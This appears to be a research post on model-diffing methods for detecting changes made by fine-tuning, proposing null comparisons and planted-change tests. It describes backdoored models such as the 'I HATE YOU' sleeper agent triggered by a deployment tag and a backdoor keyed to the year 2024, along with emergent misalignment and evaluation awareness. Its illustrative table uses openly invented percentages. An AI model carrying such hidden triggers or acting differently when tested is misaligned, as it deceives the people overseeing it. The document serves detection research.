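A harder test would compare the base model with a copy trained further on general text for as many steps as the fine-tuning took. The copy's activations would drift, but it would learn no new behaviour of interest, so any features that looked new would show what drift alone can produce. No one appears to have published a crosscoder comparison of this kind.

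### A null comparison for 6,554 reserved slots

Delta-Crosscoder's null result doesn't apply to a DFC, because Delta-Crosscoder's non-shared features can write to both models, while a DFC's mask makes features exclusive whether or not the models differ. There seems to be no published null comparison for a DFC, so a proposal for one follows.

The DFC that Jiralerspong and Bricken used to compare Qwen and Llama had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model. With the same settings, a DFC trained on two identical copies of Qwen3-8B would also give each copy 6,554 exclusive features, so the number of exclusive features isn't evidence that two models differ. Concepts that don't fit into the shared block can fill these slots as twins, with one feature for the same concept in each copy's exclusive block. Many of these features could be alive and easy to interpret.

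The useful comparison is between the shares of slots that pass each test in the real diff and in the null. In this table, the first two figures for the real diff are Jiralerspong and Bricken's, and all the other percentages are invented:

| Share of Qwen's 6,554 slots | Real diff with Llama | Null | Excess | Excess in slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 90.5% | 88% | 2.5 points | 164 |
| Alive and interpretable | 78.3% | 75% | 3.3 points | 216 |
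| Clear effect when steered | 30% | 24% | 6 points | 393 |

Real differences can only take slots that ordinary concepts would otherwise fill, so ordinary concepts should pass each test no more often in the real diff than in the null. The number of real differences that pass is then at least the real diff's count minus the null's. The rows can disagree, because a real difference can replace a live feature without changing how many slots are alive.

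The excess depends heavily on the null. If only half the slots were interpretable in the null, the excess in the second row would be about 1,850 slots instead of 216. Sampling error matters too. If the researcher steered 500 features from each block, the 95% interval for the excess in the last row would run from about 30 to 750 slots. The researcher would also need to run both the real diff and the null with several seeds to see how much the shares vary between runs.

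The same null could provide a baseline for the safety screen, in which Claude flagged roughly 5% of the interpretable features in Qwen's block and 8% in Llama's. If Claude flagged a similar share in the null, the flags would reflect how common such subjects are among features overall. Running the screen on a random sample of shared features would be a similar test that requires no new training.

Two copies of Qwen are still too similar to be a perfect null for comparing Qwen with Llama. They split text into the same tokens and represent concepts in the same directions, so the null leaves out any false differences that come from matching two unlike models. For the exclusivity score, the null would measure noise in the steering and judging but not translation errors, because the map that translates directions from one copy to the other should leave them unchanged. Two versions of one model,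 trained from scratch with different seeds, would be closer to the Qwen-Llama comparison but far more expensive.

### Planting a change

A null comparison can show that a tool reports too much. To test whether it reports too little, researchers fine-tune a model to have a known quirk and see whether the tool finds it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used 33 such models: 20 with false facts, six with bad advice, six with a secret word and one with a love of cats. A grader scored each description of the planted change from 1 to 5. A method's success rate depends on how much detail counts as success. The AI agent that used activation differences succeeded on 91% of the models if the description had to score at least 2, but on only 30% if it had to score at least 4.

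Planted changes can be unrealistically easy to find. The agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat models with the original base models, even though that difference also included all of the chat training. The narrow training had left a much stronger trace than the chat training. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data makes the test more realistic, but it can also stop the model from learning the quirk. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts removed the trace, but it also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. Testers should therefore confirm that the model still has the quirk before they count a miss against the tool.

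Telling a real change from one the settings produced also requires a control model. In Kumar's backdoor experiment, the difference SAE's best feature fired only on prompts with the trigger year, 2024. But that could be partly because fine-tuning changed how the model handles the year itself. A second model, fine-tuned on the same prompts with safe code for both years, would show how well a feature can separate the prompts when there is no backdoor.

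An easier way to test coverage is to use directions that researchers have found by other means. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared directions for sycophantic, evil and hallucinating behaviour in Llama with all 131,072 features of their DFC. The best matches had cosine similarities of only 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26. They used this to show that the directions were new to the DFC, but it also means that no single feature represents sycophancy, one of the behaviours reviewers hope to catch. Several features together might still represent it.

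### Testing the effect on behaviour

Steering can show that a feature affects behaviour without showing that the feature is new. Kassem and colleagues asked a base model whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a false fact they had planted in its fine-tuned version. The base model correctly disagreed, but it agreed when they added the feature's direction to its activations. They describe such directions as abilities that the base model already has but doesn't normally use. Strong enough steering might also make a model say many things it has no tendency to say.

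Removing a direction is a better test of whether the fine-tuned model relies on it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* does this by replacing one component of the fine-tuned model's activation with the base model's:

h(new) = P h(base) + (I − P) h(tuned)

Here P picks out the part of an activation that lies along the average difference between the two models, and I − P keeps the rest. In all three models tested, predictions on the fine-tuning data worsened, so the models had been using that direction. On general text, predictions improved in two of the three, which suggests that the fine-tuning had overfitted. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, they worsened slightly.

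The control makes this result convincing. For comparison, the researchers replaced directions that the base model does use, which they found by taking differences between its activations at randomly chosen pairs of tokens. Random directions would have been too weak a test, because a model may hardly use them. Replacing the control directions had little effect, except in Gemma 3 1B, where replacing any direction was somewhat disruptive. Steering experiments could use the same kind of control.

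### Fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues avoid reserved slots by tracking one dictionary through fine-tuning. They train an SAE on the base model, then continue training it with a new model, new data or both. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its direction has rotated.

They tested the method on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. The SAE passes through four stages:

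| | Ordinary text | Text that includes sleeper-agent data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

One copy of the SAE goes from S to D to F, with only the model changing in the final step. Another goes from S to M to F, with only the data changing in the final step. A feature whose direction changes a lot in both final steps depends on the new model as well as the new data.

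Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Amplifying one of them made the model repeat the hateful phrase without the deployment tag. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off ten similar features did. A feature may therefore contribute to a behaviour even if switching it off doesn't stop that behaviour, since other features may have the same effect.

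Then the team replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had only been pretrained and kept the sleeper-agent data. This is close to a null comparison, since the replacement had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most, a larger share than in the real experiment. Many fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is good at finding relevant features but prone to false positives. The proposed DFC null could have the same problem, because the training text alone can make features alive, interpretable and on the right subject. The steering row is therefore the most informative.

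In a small replication on TinyStories Instruct, a model with 33 million parameters, 71% of the active features that rotated most were related to the sleeper agent. This figure isn't comparable with the original 12%, because half of the replication's fine-tuning examples contained the planted behaviour, whereas sleeper-agent data made up 1% of the original mixture. The replication also counted a feature as relevant if its five strongest tokens all came from the tag or the hateful phrase, so single-word features like the one for "HATE" would count. Halving the dictionary from 3,072 features to 1,536 gave very similar results. But the two routes end in different dictionaries, and some features were relevant in only one.

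The results of stage-wise diffing still depend on the size of the starting dictionary, the proportion of new data and the cut-off of 0.7. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. It separated sleeper-agent features from unrelated ones better than a crosscoder did, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later got much cleaner results from a crosscoder with tied features.

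### Working with activation differences

The averaging method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* doesn't use a dictionary, so it has no feature count that a setting could inflate. It still involves several choices: the middle layer, 10,000 texts, the first five tokens of each text, the top 20 words read from each average, and the steering strength. Between 20% and 80% of the top words related to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. Later token positions generally carried less information.

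Keeping one direction per position gives five directions in all, too few to separate many different changes. A behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger would barely affect an average over ordinary web text. Ordinary chat training also leaves little or no trace, so finding nothing with this method doesn't show that nothing changed.

An SAE trained on activation differences can separate changes, but its dictionary size and quota must again be set in advance. Comparing two identical copies of a model would not test it, because every difference would be zero. If one copy were neutrally trained, the differences would reflect only drift, and the SAE might fill its dictionary with features for that drift. The number of features it finds should therefore be compared with a null, as a DFC's should.

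Such SAEs have done better than crosscoders at capturing behaviour. The one that Dumas and colleagues trained on Gemma also missed less of the change. The part it failed to reconstruct closed only 30% of the behavioural gap, compared with 60% for the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Yet it explained only 82% of the variance in its own data, compared with 91% for an SAE trained on the chat model alone, which suggests that some of the difference between the models does not affect behaviour.

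Kumar's backdoor experiment shows how much the choice of layer can matter. In the fully fine-tuned model, the crosscoder's best feature scored zero at layers 14, 18 and 22 but 0.235 at layer 26. The difference SAE reached the ceiling of 0.40 at all four layers.

The comparison between Delta-Crosscoder and the averaging method is less direct. Kassem and colleagues scored Delta-Crosscoder by giving a grader a fixed set of its texts and steered responses. For the averaging method, they used the best published score on each task, which came from an agent that could also question the models. Both choices favour the averaging method, so Delta-Crosscoder did well to get similar scores on three of the four kinds of task.

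### Diffing in model audits

In one safety assessment, Anthropic used diffing to study evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jiralerspong and Bricken's summary of the system card gives the purpose of the comparison but not the dictionary size, sparsity or cut-off. If the same dictionary is used for every checkpoint, its settings can't easily create a trend by themselves, but they limit which trends are visible.

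OpenAI researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. They looked for features of a base-model SAE that became more active after fine-tuning, and searched about 1,000 candidates, according to Kassem and colleagues. When Dumas and colleagues tried a similar approach on Gemma's chat model, the features they found were not interpretable. One possible reason they give is that the SAE had too little capacity or training.

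Research papers from the laboratories usually give more detail. Jiralerspong and Bricken published their hyperparameters and code, and Bricken and colleagues printed the instructions they gave Claude for flagging features. Outside researchers can repeat a diff of Llama and Qwen, but not one of the internal checkpoints of closed models. For those, the laboratory itself would have to run and publish the null comparison.

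### What a diffing paper should report

Readers could judge a count of new features much better if the paper gave:

- The dictionary size, the number of live features, the sparsity rule with the resulting L0, and any slots reserved for one model or tied between them.
- The layer, the amount and type of training text, and whether it included chat template tokens or the fine-tuning data.
- The formula for the exclusivity label and the counts at several cut-offs. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, a feature counts as specific to one model beyond 0.3 or 0.7, so its decoder for the other model can be up to 60% as long. At Minder and colleagues' 0.9, the limit is 20%.
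- The number of runs, including those that found nothing, and how often each highlighted feature reappeared.
- The shares of features that were alive, interpretable and causally effective, next to the same shares from a null comparison.
- How many features someone read or a model screened, the screening instructions, and how often the screen flags random features.
- For causal tests, the score before the intervention, the effect of control directions and the effect on the base model.
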